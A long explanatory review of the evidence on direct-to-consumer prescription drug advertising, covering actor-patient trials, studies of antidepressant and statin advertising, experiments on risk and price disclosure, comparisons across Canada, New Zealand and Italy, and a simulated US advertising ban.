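Minimally acceptable care meant at least one of an antidepressant, a referral to a mental health specialist, or a follow-up visit within two weeks. Doctors offered none of these to 44% of the actors who described major depression and made no request. That share fell to 10% when actors asked for a brand. An advertisement that prompts a depressed person to speak up can therefore prevent undertreatment. But brand requests also raised prescribing for adjustment disorder from 10% to 55%, and many of those prescriptions would probably have done a real patient little good.

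Naming a brand also seems to have impaired the doctors' judgement. Without a request, they prescribed for major depression 21 percentage points more often than for adjustment disorder. The gap widened to 37 points when the actor asked about medicine in general, and disappeared when the actor named a brand. Each combination of illness and request had only about 50 visits, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The 16-point difference between brand and general requests in adjustment disorder is within the margin of error, but the 23-point difference in major depression is harder to attribute to chance.

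Whether such requests do more good than harm depends on who makes them. Brand requests add 22 prescriptions per 100 patients with major depression and 45 per 100 with adjustment disorder. The appropriate added prescriptions therefore outnumber the doubtful ones only if more than two depressed patients ask for every one with adjustment disorder. General requests add 45 and 29, so two depressed patients for every three with adjustment disorder would be enough. The trial could not measure the actual ratio because the researchers assigned the illnesses.

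The researchers also assigned the requests, so the trial measured the effect of asking, and advertising matters only as far as it makes people ask. Most viewers probably never do, which would explain why requests affect prescribing much more than extra advertising does. Between 53% and 61% of the doctors approached agreed to take part, and doctors suspected an actor in 13% of visits, but neither figure seems likely to explain differences this large.

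Doctors respond to requests for other drugs too. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026), which has petitioned FDA to ban DTCA, cites two video experiments that McKinlay and colleagues published in 2014. Actors playing patients with knee osteoarthritis or symptoms of sciatica asked either for a specific painkiller (oxycodone or celecoxib) or for something to help with the pain. Doctors were more likely to prescribe the painkiller if the actor had named it, although both drugs could cause more complications than the alternatives.

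### What the additional prescriptions are worth

Actors have no illness to recover from, so the trial could not show whether the additional prescriptions did any good. In the 2022 antidepressant study, Shapiro tried to find out for real patients, using insurance claims and employers' personnel records. The 0.3% rise in new prescriptions that followed 10% more advertising cost about $32 million. Workers then missed fewer days, and Shapiro valued the reduction in absence at about $770 million, roughly 24 times the cost of the prescriptions. Companies spent about $300 million on antidepressant DTCA in 2012, so 10% more would have cost about $30 million, and the benefit would still be about 12 times the combined cost.

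In a summary of the 2018 version, Shapiro concludes that the average prescription that resulted from advertising was not a mistake. More advertising did not increase reported adverse effects or make patients more likely to abandon treatment, and it had no meaningful effect on drug prices or the share of patients who took generics. The Medicare study was less reassuring, since people who started treatment because of advertising took their drugs less regularly, but it covered five drug classes, not only antidepressants.

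The direction of the benefit Shapiro estimates is more certain than its size. The effect is hard to detect statistically, as Shapiro acknowledges, because many things besides depression keep people off work and antidepressants take about six weeks on average to start helping. The reduction in absence came mostly from workers who tended to miss more days. The finding also depends on the comparison across television borders, since a simple correlation in Shapiro's *Online Appendix* shows more absence where there was more advertising. Even if the benefit were 95% smaller, it would still cover the cost of the prescriptions. The estimate leaves out the value to patients of feeling better, as well as minor side effects, such as headaches, that they never report to a doctor.

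Critics of DTCA also have strong evidence about which drugs companies choose to advertise. *Therapeutic Value of Drugs Frequently Marketed Using Direct-to-Consumer Television Advertising* (Patel, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) reports how public agencies in Canada, France and Germany rated the drugs that companies advertised most on American television from 2015 to 2021. Only 20 of the 73 rated drugs offered at least a moderate improvement over existing treatments. Companies spent $6.4 billion on television advertising for those 20 and $15.9 billion on the other 53. The researchers used each drug's most favourable rating, so they may have overestimated the share of valuable drugs.

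A drug that is no better than its rivals can still help someone who was taking nothing. Varenicline, a drug for quitting smoking, was among the most heavily advertised of the 53 low-rated drugs. A smoker who already uses a similar treatment has little to gain from switching to it, but one who has never tried any treatment may gain a great deal. Shapiro measured the effect of bringing new patients into treatment, while the agencies compared each drug with the alternatives. Because advertising mostly adds new patients, many of whom end up on a different drug from the one advertised, the low ratings only partly weaken the case for DTCA. They matter more for patients who switch to the advertised brand, or start on it when a cheap generic would have worked as well.

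Patel and colleagues suggest that doctors recognise and prescribe the most valuable drugs without advertising, so companies have more reason to advertise the others. If so, an advertising ban would do little to slow adoption of the best drugs.

New patients benefit only if they need treatment, and whether new statin patients do is disputed. Public Citizen cites a 2013 study in which Niederdeppe and colleagues found that people who saw more statin advertisements were more likely to have a diagnosis of high cholesterol and to take a statin. Statin use rose mainly among people at low risk of heart disease. Chang and colleagues found in 2017 that advertising was associated with more statin sales and more visits for high cholesterol, but only among people aged 18 to 45. These are correlations, and companies may advertise where people already worry about cholesterol. But if the new patients are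 at low risk, the estimate of 7,500 avoided heart attacks in the statin study is too high.

New drugs also pose a different danger, because their risks may not be known when the advertising starts. Merck's Vioxx reached the market in 1999 and became one of the most heavily advertised drugs in the country. Merck reportedly learned as early as 2000 that the drug might harm the heart, but it kept spending more than $100 million a year on advertisements. Bradford and colleagues found that the advertising increased doctor visits and Vioxx prescriptions. More than 80 million patients had received prescriptions for Vioxx by the time Merck withdrew it in 2004. Shapiro's result for antidepressants can't be extended to a case like this. The Becker Friedman Institute, a University of Chicago research centre, notes in its account of the study that results might differ for other types of drug.

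### Do viewers take in the risks?

US law relies on disclosure to make drug advertisements safe, but adding minor side effects to the list of risks can make a drug seem safer. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements*, played the soundtrack of a real commercial for the antidepressant Cymbalta to 804 Americans. Half heard the full version, and half heard one that left out three of the minor side effects. People who heard the full version rated the drug's side effects as less severe, even though they correctly recalled more of the major ones (3.2 on average, versus 2.8).

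The researchers' explanation is that people average the severity of side effects when they should add it up. If a listener rates stroke and suicidal thoughts at 9 out of 10 for severity, and dry mouth and headache at 1, the two serious risks alone average 9 and all four average 5, although the drug with four side effects is no safer. In the Cymbalta experiment, people who heard only the major side effects rated the drug as more dangerous the more of them they remembered. Among people who heard the full list, remembering more side effects made no difference to the rating.

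The same thing happened with printed material for a sleeping pill, an attention deficit drug and another antidepressant. Across the experiments, including minor side effects modestly lowered perceived severity, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. When the researchers printed the major side effects in large, bold red type and the minor ones in small black type, the ratings returned to the level for major side effects alone. The evidence that long lists also make drugs more attractive is weaker. In several of the experiments the list had no direct effect on attractiveness, and Sivanathan and Kakkar inferred an indirect one from the link between perceived severity and appeal.

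Including severe risks has the opposite effect, as the averaging explanation would predict. Markell, Odouard and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer Perceptions of Safety Information in Direct-to-Consumer Print Advertisements for Alzheimer Drugs*, showed 1,007 American adults one of four advertisements for an invented drug, using trial data for lecanemab, a real drug that can cause severe brain swelling and bleeding. When the advertisement described the benefits and common side effects in words, people's willingness to use or recommend the drug averaged 2.93 on a five-point scale. Adding the severe side effects lowered it to 2.49. Replacing the words with numbers, without mentioning the severe side effects, lowered it more, to 2.19. Doing both lowered it to 2.14, only slightly below the result for numbers alone.

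Numbers also lowered people's estimate of how well the drug worked, from 3.05 to 2.45. The verbal description had evidently led them to imagine a larger benefit than the trial found. Only 16% of the people invited completed the survey, and the result may not apply to drugs with larger benefits, but it points to a weakness in the US rules, which do not require advertisements to give numbers. Klara, Kim and Ross reviewed 97 advertisements and found that none gave numbers for the risks and only a quarter gave them for the benefits, according to Public Citizen.

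The pictures in commercials may also make the risks harder to understand. King, Koppenhafer and Madrigal found that commercials contain more movement and more positive, complex images while the narrator reads the risks than at other times, and they suspect that companies do this on purpose. They analyzed the commercials but not what viewers learned from them. FDA's experiment found no such effect on understanding, so the evidence against cheerful pictures remains weak.

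### Does it help to show the price?

Price disclosure has appealed to politicians of both parties, and HHS once tried to require it in television drug advertisements. Eisenberg, Singh and Sood (2022) tested it in *Association of Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs With Consumer Health-Related Intentions*. They randomly assigned 2,874 Americans aged 40 to 64 who were at risk of heart disease to watch five minutes of real commercials for heart drugs, the same commercials with prices added, or commercials for products such as electronics.

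In an experiment by Eisenberg and colleagues, adding prices to drug advertisements did not measurably change people's intentions, their beliefs about their health or their opinions of drug companies. An earlier experiment by Garrett and colleagues found that prices did influence people, but it used an invented diabetes drug that cost $15,500 a month. Eisenberg and colleagues conclude that a price may matter only when it is shocking. The prices they showed were also what the manufacturer receives after discounts, not what an insured patient pays at the pharmacy.

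The commercials had small effects. People who saw them were about five percentage points less likely to say they were "very unlikely" to switch medication, and six points less likely to say they were "very unlikely" to search for the drug online. They were no more likely to say they would ask a doctor about the drug. The commercials didn't weaken viewers' intentions to eat well or be active, as critics worry drug advertisements do, and viewers were slightly more likely to agree that both were important. The researchers measured intentions after a single sitting, in people who had seen drug advertisements for decades. A stricter statistical correction for the number of outcomes weakened the results.

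### What one commercial taught Italian viewers

People in a country that bans DTCA have seen far less of it, so they are better subjects for testing whether it informs patients. Supporters of lifting Europe's ban argue that patients would become better informed and more "empowered", meaning more confident and in control of their care. Schulz, Crosignani and Petrocchi (2023), in *Critical Test of the Beneficial Consequences of Lifting the Ban*, tested this claim on 180 people in Italy. Some read a short text on depression based on World Health Organization material, some watched a subtitled American commercial for Rexulti, a drug taken alongside an antidepressant, and some did both. They then answered questions about depression and its treatment.

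| Average score | Text only | Commercial only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms and prevalence (out of 2) | 1.70 | 0.93 | 1.75 |
| Treatments (out of 2) | 1.91 | 1.67 | 1.79 |
| Side effects of antidepressants (out of 3) | 1.01 | 2.09 | 2.14 |
| General literacy about depression (out of 22) | 13.67 | 11.93 | 14.19 |

The commercial did not make people feel more empowered than the text did. People who saw it scored lower on knowledge than people who read the text, except on side effects, where they scored much higher. Schulz and colleagues conclude that lifting the ban would not make people more literate about depression. But everyone in the experiment received some information, so we can't tell whether the commercial taught people nothing about symptoms or just less than a text written for that purpose. Each group also did best on the topics its material covered. The text described symptoms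 and treatments, and the researchers drew the side-effect questions from the commercial.

Viewers learned more from the side-effect warnings than from the rest of the commercial, even though the narrator read them at high speed. US law requires these warnings, so the commercial's clearest educational benefit came from regulation. The experiment was small, and most participants had a degree. They answered the questions straight after watching, so the experiment did not show how much they would have remembered a week later.

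### The argument against a ban, and the replies

In November 2025 Abby Alpert of the University of Pennsylvania and Neeraj Sood of the University of Southern California, who co-wrote the Medicare study, argued against a ban in *Assessing the Case Against Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements*, which the USC Schaeffer Center also published. They concede that DTCA leads to some overuse, but argue that a ban would be a poor way to reduce it because it would also deter people who need treatment. Public Citizen responds directly to several of their points in its 2026 petition.

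Reviewers in one study classed about 43% of the drug advertisements they examined as objectively true, 55% as potentially misleading and 2% as false. Alpert and Sood reply that such judgements are subjective and that nobody has linked misleading advertisements to widespread harm. They add that regulators can monitor television commercials more easily than sales visits to doctors' offices, and they favour better enforcement as the answer to bad advertisements.

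Public Citizen replies that the harm is inherent in the advertisements, since a commercial can follow every rule and still leave viewers with a false impression. The Alzheimer's experiment supports this, because people rated the drug more highly when its benefits were described in words than when they saw the numbers. Public Citizen also argues that numbers would not fix the problem because most people lack the statistical training to use them, but its own petition cites evidence to the contrary. In an experiment by Woloshin, Schwartz and Welch, people who saw a table of results rated a drug as less effective, as in the Alzheimer's study. If people adjust their views when they see the figures, FDA could require the figures instead of banning the advertisements.

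The dispute centres on whether doctors and insurers filter out unsuitable requests, as Alpert and Sood argue. Public Citizen responds with an evidence review by Franquiz and McGuire, in which doctors granted between 39% and 77% of requests for specific drugs, although they considered nearly half of those prescriptions potentially inappropriate. In a national survey, 23% of adults said they would probably change doctors if theirs refused. In the actor trial, which Alpert and Sood themselves cite, doctors prescribed an antidepressant to more than half of the actors presenting with adjustment disorder who asked for a brand. Doctors clearly filter requests, but less reliably than Alpert and Sood's argument requires. The trial did not test insurers.

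Under the US "learned intermediary" doctrine, a drug company meets its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. *Regulating Direct to Consumer Prescription Drug Advertising in the United States* (Pomeranz, Hanson and Mozaffarian, 2026) explains that this can shield the company from liability even when a patient relied on its advertisement and was harmed. Kaiser Permanente (2025), a health insurer and hospital group with an interest in lower drug spending, points out that some online clinics now combine advertising with prescribing for conditions such as obesity and hair loss. Doctors are a less independent check on treatments that their employers advertise.

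Alpert and Sood also count the visits themselves as a benefit, because doctors often diagnose unrelated problems and patients may keep coming back for years. Public Citizen objects that an advertisement is seldom the only reason for a visit. This objection is weak, because an advertisement can be the deciding reason without being the only one.

Both sides cite evidence selectively. Alpert and Sood cite a 2020 review of research on doctors and patients to report that most prescribers thought DTCA had a neutral effect on their conversations with patients, while Public Citizen cites the same review to report that many doctors felt pressure to prescribe. Public Citizen describes the extra prescribing in the actor trial but not the better care for major depression, and it claims that DTCA has no measurable public health benefit without addressing Shapiro's study. Alpert and Sood do not discuss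 Vioxx when they say that evidence of widespread harm is limited. They also suggest that a ban might reduce investment in new drugs, or fill the airtime with advertisements for fast food and supplements, but they cite no evidence that either would happen.

Several researchers prefer something between a ban and the present rules. Kravitz, the first author of the actor trial, argued for regulating DTCA rather than banning it in *What Are the Public Health Effects of Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertising?* (2006), a published debate. Patel and colleagues suggest limiting DTCA to drugs of high therapeutic or public health value, or requiring companies to disclose how their drugs compare with rivals, though they expect a constitutional challenge. The Becker Friedman Institute raises the option of public service announcements that name no brand. The actor trial offers some support for this, because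 actors who asked about medicine in general got the best care for major depression and fewer doubtful prescriptions than those who named a brand. Governments would probably have to fund these announcements, since much of the benefit to a company that paid for them would go to its rivals.

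## Do countries that allow drug advertising prescribe differently?

Within the United States, more drug advertising leads to more prescriptions. If that holds generally, Americans and New Zealanders should take more prescription drugs than they would under a ban. This is hard to test by comparing their totals with those of countries that forbid DTCA, because the countries differ in so many other ways.

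### Why national totals prove little

Mintzes, Barer and colleagues (2003), in *How does direct-to-consumer advertising (DTCA) affect prescribing*, surveyed patients and doctors in Sacramento, California, and Vancouver, Canada, where drug advertising laws differ. In Sacramento, 41% of patients received at least one new prescription at their visit, compared with 25% in Vancouver. About 6% of Sacramento patients asked for an advertised drug and left with a new prescription, compared with 3% in Vancouver. Even if none of these patients would have received a prescription without asking, their requests explain only about 3 points of the 16-point gap. Advertising may also have prompted visits by patients who didn't ask for a drug, but the cities differed in other ways too.

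The patients' insurance differed, with about 24% of those in Vancouver paying the full cost of their medicines, compared with 5% in Sacramento. Most of the Vancouver doctors earned a fee for each service, while most of the Sacramento doctors drew a salary. More patients received refills in Vancouver (25%) than in Sacramento (18%), so counting only new prescriptions exaggerates the difference in how many drugs people took.

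Differences in drug regulation also affect the comparison. The arthritis drug Enbrel went on sale in the United States in 1998, but Canada did not approve it until December 2000, so Americans used more of it during those two years for a reason unrelated to advertising. The allergy drug Claritin needed a prescription in the United States but not in Canada, so a count of prescriptions would miss many of its Canadian users.

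Advertising's effect is probably also too small to detect by comparing countries whose prescribing differs by tens of per cent for other reasons. In Sinkinson and Starc's simulation, a US ban on statin advertising reduced the number of statin patients by about 2%.

### American commercials in Canada

Canada offers a better test, because its English speakers see far more American television than its French speakers, for whom foreign television made up under 5% of viewing in the early 2000s. Law, Majumdar and Soumerai (2008), in *Effect of illicit direct to consumer advertising on use of etanercept*, therefore expected an American advertising campaign to raise prescribing in the English-speaking provinces but have little effect in Quebec.

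They looked for drugs that companies began advertising in the United States between 2003 and 2005, that Canada had already approved, and that had no branded commercials on Canadian television. Three drugs qualified: Enbrel (etanercept) for rheumatoid arthritis, the nasal spray Nasonex (mometasone) for allergies, and Zelnorm (tegaserod) for women with a form of irritable bowel syndrome. By the end of 2006, companies had spent between $194 million and $314 million advertising each drug to Americans.

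The researchers estimated monthly prescriptions from January 2002 to December 2006, using records from about 2,700 pharmacies, a third of those in Canada. For each month, they subtracted Quebec's prescribing rate from the rate in eight English-speaking provinces, then tested whether the difference grew when the American campaign started. This removes any steady difference between Quebec and the other provinces, and the effect of anything that changed prescribing equally in both, such as a new clinical trial. A change in one province's drug coverage could still distort the result if it happened just as a campaign began, but the researchers found no such change. They also found no increase in visits to Canadian doctors or in free samples at those times.

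The campaigns for Enbrel and Nasonex had no measurable effect, and neither did the first campaign for Zelnorm, in February 2003. When a second Zelnorm campaign began in August 2003, monthly prescriptions per 10,000 people in the English-speaking provinces immediately rose by 0.56, or 42%, relative to Quebec. Within two years the rates in the two regions were almost identical again, although the American advertising had continued.

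Zelnorm prescriptions also jumped in Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to 56% above the level Law and colleagues expected from the earlier trend. They returned to that trend by about mid-2005. The larger American increase fits the idea that people who see more advertising respond more. But the researchers had no unexposed group of Americans for comparison. Medicaid patients also used Zelnorm more than Canadians did before the August campaign, and their use was growing faster.

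There are several possible reasons why advertising affected prescriptions for only one of the three drugs, Zelnorm. It was the only drug Canada had approved for its condition, so a doctor who agreed to treat the condition had no approved alternative to prescribe. Patients who saw a commercial for Enbrel needed a referral to a specialist to get it. Nasonex had several competitors, and its advertising may have protected its existing sales without adding new ones.

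Leonardo Alves and colleagues put more weight on who was paying. Quebec's public drug plan covered Nasonex without restrictions, but most of the English-speaking provinces' plans did not, so viewers there may have wanted the spray but been put off by the cost. This is plausible, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because prescriptions for Zelnorm rose in Ontario and Alberta even though both provinces excluded it from their public plans. Most Canadians also had private insurance, which seldom restricted particular drugs.

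The null result for Enbrel is also stronger than the one for Nasonex. The upper limit of Enbrel's confidence interval is an immediate increase of only 0.04 prescriptions per 10,000 people a month. The interval for Nasonex runs from a fall of 10.5 to a rise of 3.3, so the study could easily have missed a real increase.

Zelnorm's success was probably brief as much because of the drug as because of the advertising. Trials suggested that for about every 17 patients who took it, one got some relief that a placebo would not have given. Most people who tried it because of the commercial would have noticed little benefit, and many probably stopped. Zelnorm later left the market in both countries over concerns about heart side effects. Law and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence that DTCA can increase the use of a drug that later proved to have safety problems.

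### What a ban cannot keep out

Canadian law banned branded drug commercials throughout the study, in Quebec as well as in the English-speaking provinces. People in Quebec saw fewer American commercials because the province's main language is French. The study therefore measures the effect of seeing more American advertising, and is weaker evidence about the effect of a ban that people cannot avoid by watching American channels.

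Even a ban that lets some advertising through reduces how much people see. In the two-city survey, 87% of the Vancouver patients had seen at least one prescription drug advertisement in the previous year, but only 16% remembered advertisements for more than three of six listed products, compared with 47% in Sacramento. Enough advertising still got past Canada's ban for one successful campaign to change prescribing.

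The leak also makes comparisons between regimes harder to interpret. English-speaking Canadians see less drug advertising than Americans but still see some, so any comparison of the two understates the effect of advertising. The same problem affects Quebec, though much less. Law and colleagues expected the internet to make cross-border exposure more important.

### Requests in Sacramento and Vancouver

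Unlike Law and colleagues, Mintzes and colleagues could see what happened in individual visits. They surveyed 1,431 adult patients of 78 doctors, in Vancouver in the summer of 2000 and in Sacramento in the spring of 2001. Patients filled in a questionnaire in the waiting room. Immediately after the visit, the doctor listed any new prescriptions and recorded whether the patient had asked for them.

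| | Sacramento | Vancouver |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who asked for an advertised drug | 7.2% | 3.3% |
| Those patients who received the drug they asked for | 78% | 72% |
| Patients who asked for a drug that companies did not advertise | 8.6% | 5.6% |
| Patients who said they had a condition that an advertised drug could treat | 29% | 22% |

Doctors in the two cities treated requests for advertised drugs much alike, and the difference between 78% and 72% is well within the margin of error. But Sacramento patients asked for advertised drugs about 2.2 times as often as patients in the other city. They also asked about 1.5 times as often for drugs that companies did not advertise, which suggests that part of the difference came from a greater willingness to ask for medicines in general.

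To test whether advertising could explain the difference, the researchers adjusted for how many of the listed advertisements each patient remembered, whether patients thought they had a condition that an advertised drug could treat, and whether they used advertising as a source of information. Before the adjustment, the odds that a Sacramento patient would ask for an advertised drug were 2.2 times those of a Vancouver patient. Afterward they were 1.5 times, and the remaining difference could have been due to chance. We would expect this if advertising caused most of the gap.

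However, people with a health problem may pay more attention to advertisements for drugs that treat it, and they would also be more likely to ask for those drugs. The season may also have affected the results. In Sacramento, 13% of patients said an advertised drug could treat their allergies, compared with 6% in Vancouver, and the Sacramento survey began in March, when pollen may have been worse.

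The researchers say the main danger in their design is "confounding by culture", or mistaking a difference between Americans and Canadians for an effect of advertising. They respond that, within each city, patients who had seen more advertising asked for more advertised drugs. This is convincing for Sacramento, where 10.6% of the patients who remembered more than three of the six products asked for an advertised drug, compared with 4.1% of the others. In Vancouver the figures were 5.9% and 2.9%, but there were only 25 requests in total, so the difference could easily be chance.

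Doctors often had doubts about the drugs they prescribed on request. For half of the 60 prescriptions for advertised drugs that patients had requested, the doctor said the drug would be only a "possible" or "unlikely" choice for a similar patient, compared with 12% of prescriptions that patients had not requested. The survey did not assess whether the drugs suited the patients, so some of the doctors' doubts may have been mistaken.

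In the survey, 86% of patients who asked for an advertised drug received a new prescription, compared with 26% of patients who asked for nothing, so those who asked were a little over three times as likely to receive one. The survey's best-known figure is higher because it is a ratio of odds, though Mintzes and colleagues write that patients who asked were nearly 17 times as likely to receive a prescription. Some of the difference would exist even if asking had no effect, because patients who ask for a drug usually have a complaint that needs treatment. The trial that sent actors to doctors with randomly assigned requests is better evidence of the effect of asking.

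In Vancouver, only 22% of the randomly selected eligible doctors agreed to take part, and the researchers then recruited 17 of their practice partners. Many of the participating doctors had ties to medical schools, and the patients were wealthier than average.

### New Zealand

New Zealand should be the more useful permissive country to study, because its publicly funded health system resembles those of many countries that ban DTCA, but the evidence on prescribing there is very limited. Much of it comes from campaigners for a ban, and no study has compared prescribing there with prescribing in a similar place that had less advertising.

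Pharmac's subsidy decisions affect which drugs are worth advertising. Patients pay little for a drug that Pharmac funds, because taxpayers cover most of the price, but a company can sell an unfunded drug only to people willing to pay for it themselves. *Trends in Antiparkinsonian Medication Use in New Zealand* notes delays in access to newer treatments for Parkinson's disease, and a company has little reason to advertise a drug that few patients can get. Advertising can also put pressure on Pharmac's decisions. Pharmac staff reported many calls from people who had seen the arthritis drug Celebrex on television and wanted to know why the state did not fund it.

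Pharmac also produced the main sales figures. *Direct to Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs in New Zealand* (Toop, Richards and colleagues, 2003), a report by academic doctors urging the health minister to ban DTCA, cites Pharmac's analysis of four subsidised drugs that companies advertised to the public.

| Drug | Use | Advertising in 2001, at list prices | Rise in dispensing, 2001 to 2002 |
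|---|---|---|---|
| Flixotide | Asthma | NZ$1.8 million | 15% |
| Oxis | Asthma | NZ$1.2 million | 253% |
| Losec | Ulcers and acid reflux | NZ$1.1 million | 57% |
| Lamisil | Fungal infections | NZ$0.8 million | 13% |

Pharmacies dispensed these four drugs 42% more often in 2002 than in 2001, and the increase made up 22% of the growth in all dispensing. Toop and colleagues present this as evidence that advertising works, but they acknowledge that Pharmac had widened access to some of the drugs and that companies were promoting them in other ways. The increases also didn't match advertising spending, since Flixotide had the largest budget but almost the smallest rise. Companies have good reason to advertise a drug when Pharmac makes it easier to get, so the figures can't separate the effect of advertising from the effect of wider access.

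The campaign for Flixotide, an orange steroid inhaler, shows more clearly how advertising can work in such a system. Many New Zealanders with asthma were using the same company's brown inhaler, which contained an older steroid. In 2002 the company advertised that it would withdraw the brown inhaler because its propellant damaged the ozone layer, and offered patients a free orange one. According to Toop and colleagues, the advertisements did not mention that a generic version of the older drug would remain available. Flixotide cost 70% more at an equivalent dose, and a review of trials found no significant difference in symptoms or asthma attacks.

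Pharmac sued, and the company changed its television advertisement. Toop and Mangin (2006) report in *The impact of advertising prescription medicines directly to consumers in New Zealand* that the two sides settled confidentially days before the hearing, so no court ruled on the claims and the full cost to the public was never disclosed. They also report that a company official later admitted choosing the timing for marketing reasons, when a generic rival was about to arrive. If this account is right, the campaign mainly moved patients who were already in treatment from one drug to a more expensive one. In the US statin studies, by contrast, most of the additional sales came from new patients.

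Toop and Mangin write that a brief television campaign for Lamisil quickly doubled national sales. Pharmac's figures show a 13% rise over a year. Both could be true if the surge was short, as it was for Zelnorm, or if the campaign ran in a different year. Either way, the doubling should not be used as an estimate of the lasting effect.

Surveys of New Zealand doctors and patients provide more opinions than measurements. Toop and colleagues sent a questionnaire to all 3,200 general practitioners and received 1,611 replies. Of these doctors, 69% had felt under pressure to prescribe advertised drugs, and 44% had started a patient on an advertised drug, or switched a patient to one, that they thought offered little extra benefit. Only 16% thought that advertising had helped their patients get necessary care earlier. The covering letter said that the researchers meant to use the answers to argue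 for a ban, so doctors who liked DTCA may have been less likely to reply. But even if none of the doctors who didn't reply had felt any pressure, about a third of the country's general practitioners would still have felt it.

The same group commissioned a telephone survey of 500 people in 2003, in which 13% said that an advertisement had at some time prompted them to ask a doctor for a prescription medicine. Of those 64 people, 62% got the drug they asked for, 17% got a different one and 19% got nothing. *'At-risk' individuals' responses to direct to consumer advertising of prescription drugs* (2017) has the same weakness, because it also relied on what 2,057 New Zealanders said they had done after seeing advertisements.

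One survey, summarised by Schulz and colleagues, asked patients, doctors and pharmacists about drug advertising in New Zealand and in Belgium, which bans DTCA. Critics outnumbered supporters in both countries, though New Zealanders were more favourable. The survey found that advertising did not substantially affect patients' behaviour or their dealings with doctors and pharmacists in either country. This finding is hard to reconcile with the complaints of New Zealand's general practitioners, but people are poor judges of how much advertising influences them, and the survey did not count prescriptions.

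### What it would take to measure the effect of the law

None of these researchers could follow a country as it changed its law. Their evidence suggests that a campaign in one country can raise prescribing across the border for a time, that patients who remember more advertising tend to ask for more advertised drugs, and that doctors grant most of those requests whether or not their own country allows DTCA. It can't show how much more medication Americans or New Zealanders take because their law is permissive, or whether they are healthier for it, so a ban could still make a difference.

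A ban on direct-to-consumer drug advertising in New Zealand would provide a much better test. Researchers could compare monthly dispensing of the advertised drugs before and after the ban with dispensing in Australia, where such advertising is already illegal. They could also compare it with dispensing of drugs that companies had never advertised, and would have to account for any changes in what Pharmac funded at the same time. New Zealanders would still see some drug advertising online, as Canadians did on American television, so the test would measure the effect of a ban that doesn't block all advertising.

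## Where does promotion go when one channel is closed?

If New Zealand or the United States banned DTCA, drug companies would still have money to promote their drugs, and the effect of the ban would depend partly on how they spent it. Economists call advertising to patients and detailing to doctors substitutes if one can replace the other. A company that lost its commercials would then send out more representatives, and prescribing might hardly change. The two are complements if each makes the other more effective, for example because a commercial prompts a patient to ask about a drug that a representative has already described to the doctor. In that case, the company would gain less from each visit after the ban and pay for fewer of them.

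In *Potential Effects of a Ban on Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of New Prescription Drugs* (2011), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses proposed laws for the US Congress, considered proposals to bar DTCA during the first two years after a drug's approval. It predicted that companies would expand their marketing to doctors to replace at least some of the lost advertising, so prescriptions would probably fall for some drugs and change little for others. This prediction may not apply to a permanent ban, because a company that expects to advertise on television in the third year has a reason to spend the first two winning over doctors, and a permanent ban would remove that reason.

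### A simulated ban in four drug markets

*Pharmaceutical Advertising in Dynamic Equilibrium* (Dubois and Pakes, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about a permanent ban on all DTCA. It uses promotion records from 2005 to 2014 for the US markets for drugs that treat high cholesterol, depression, asthma and ulcers. In an average quarter, 8% to 19% of the products in each market were advertised to the public, and 29% to 63% were promoted through detailing. No company advertised a drug to the public without also promoting it to doctors, and drugs with more of one kind of promotion usually had more of the other.

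This pattern fits complements but doesn't prove them, because a company would spend heavily on both for any drug that earned a lot. Dubois and Pakes therefore built a model of each market. In the model, each person with the condition takes one of the available drugs or none. The choice depends on the price, the active ingredient and a score called perceived quality, which the researchers set for each drug in each quarter so that the model reproduces actual sales. Leaving out some minor terms, promotion changes the score like this:

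quality now = ρ × quality last quarter + β × log(1 + detailing) + β × log(1 + DTCA)

The estimates of ρ run from 0.93 to 0.96, so a drug keeps between 74% and 86% of its standing after a year. Because the model uses logarithms, each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The model gives both kinds of promotion the same β because the researchers tested for a difference and found none.

Companies in the model keep spending on each kind of promotion until another dollar would bring in less than a dollar of future profit. Because no real company could work out the best response to every possible move by its rivals, the researchers assume only that companies predict correctly in situations that keep recurring, which they call experience-based equilibrium. To simulate a ban, they set DTCA to zero and let companies choose their detailing again.

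| Effect of the simulated ban | Cholesterol | Depression | Asthma | Ulcers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on detailing | −9.2% | −66.2% | −7.0% | −72.1% |
| Profits, all drugs | −12.4% | −13.0% | −30.6% | −5.0% |
| Profits, branded drugs | −14.3% | −18.2% | −33.6% | −5.8% |
| Profits, generics | +8.4% | +3.6% | +5.8% | +5.1% |
| Share of patients taking any drug | 42.6% to 41.2% | 44.8% to 43.0% | 31.1% to 28.4% | 60.8% to 60.4% |

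The table compares the ban with the model's prediction for a market that allows DTCA. The paper's headline range for lost profits, from under 5% for ulcer drugs to 27.5% for asthma drugs, uses a slightly different baseline. Detailing fell in all four markets, so companies did not shift the DTCA money to promotion aimed at doctors. Profits also fell, even though companies no longer spent anything on DTCA.

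Dubois and Pakes suggest why the drop in detailing varies so much between conditions. People with depression often don't recognise that they need treatment, so advertising does more to bring them to a doctor. High cholesterol usually shows up in a test that the doctor ordered, and people with asthma notice their own symptoms. Ulcers were becoming rare, and companies were already cutting promotion of ulcer drugs.

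The complementarity in the model comes from its demand equation. In the simplest version of such a model, a small improvement in perceived quality raises a drug's market share, s, in proportion to s × (1 − s). That product is 0.0475 for a drug with 5% of the market and 0.09 for a drug with 10%, so the same improvement adds almost twice as much share to the more popular drug. DTCA makes a drug more popular, so each sales visit then raises its sales more. The researchers tested whether informed patients meeting informed doctors added to this, by checking whether detailing improves a drug's perceived quality more when its company is also advertising to the public. They found no such effect in three markets and a small negative one in asthma, so they left it out. The complementarity is plausible, but it follows largely from the equation the researchers chose, and they never observed companies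 losing a channel.

Shapiro found that sales visits for antidepressants did not follow television advertising, which is a reason to doubt the 66% fall. But a permanent ban could still change national budgets over several years, and comparisons between neighbouring counties would miss that.

Part of the gain for generics also comes from the model's assumptions. A company's promotion raises only its own drug's score, so it can take patients from a generic but cannot bring the generic new ones. The statin and Medicare studies are better evidence on this point because they allowed for the possibility that advertising helps other drugs, and they found that brand advertising increased sales of drugs nobody advertised. If they are right, the simulation also underestimates how many people would go without treatment.

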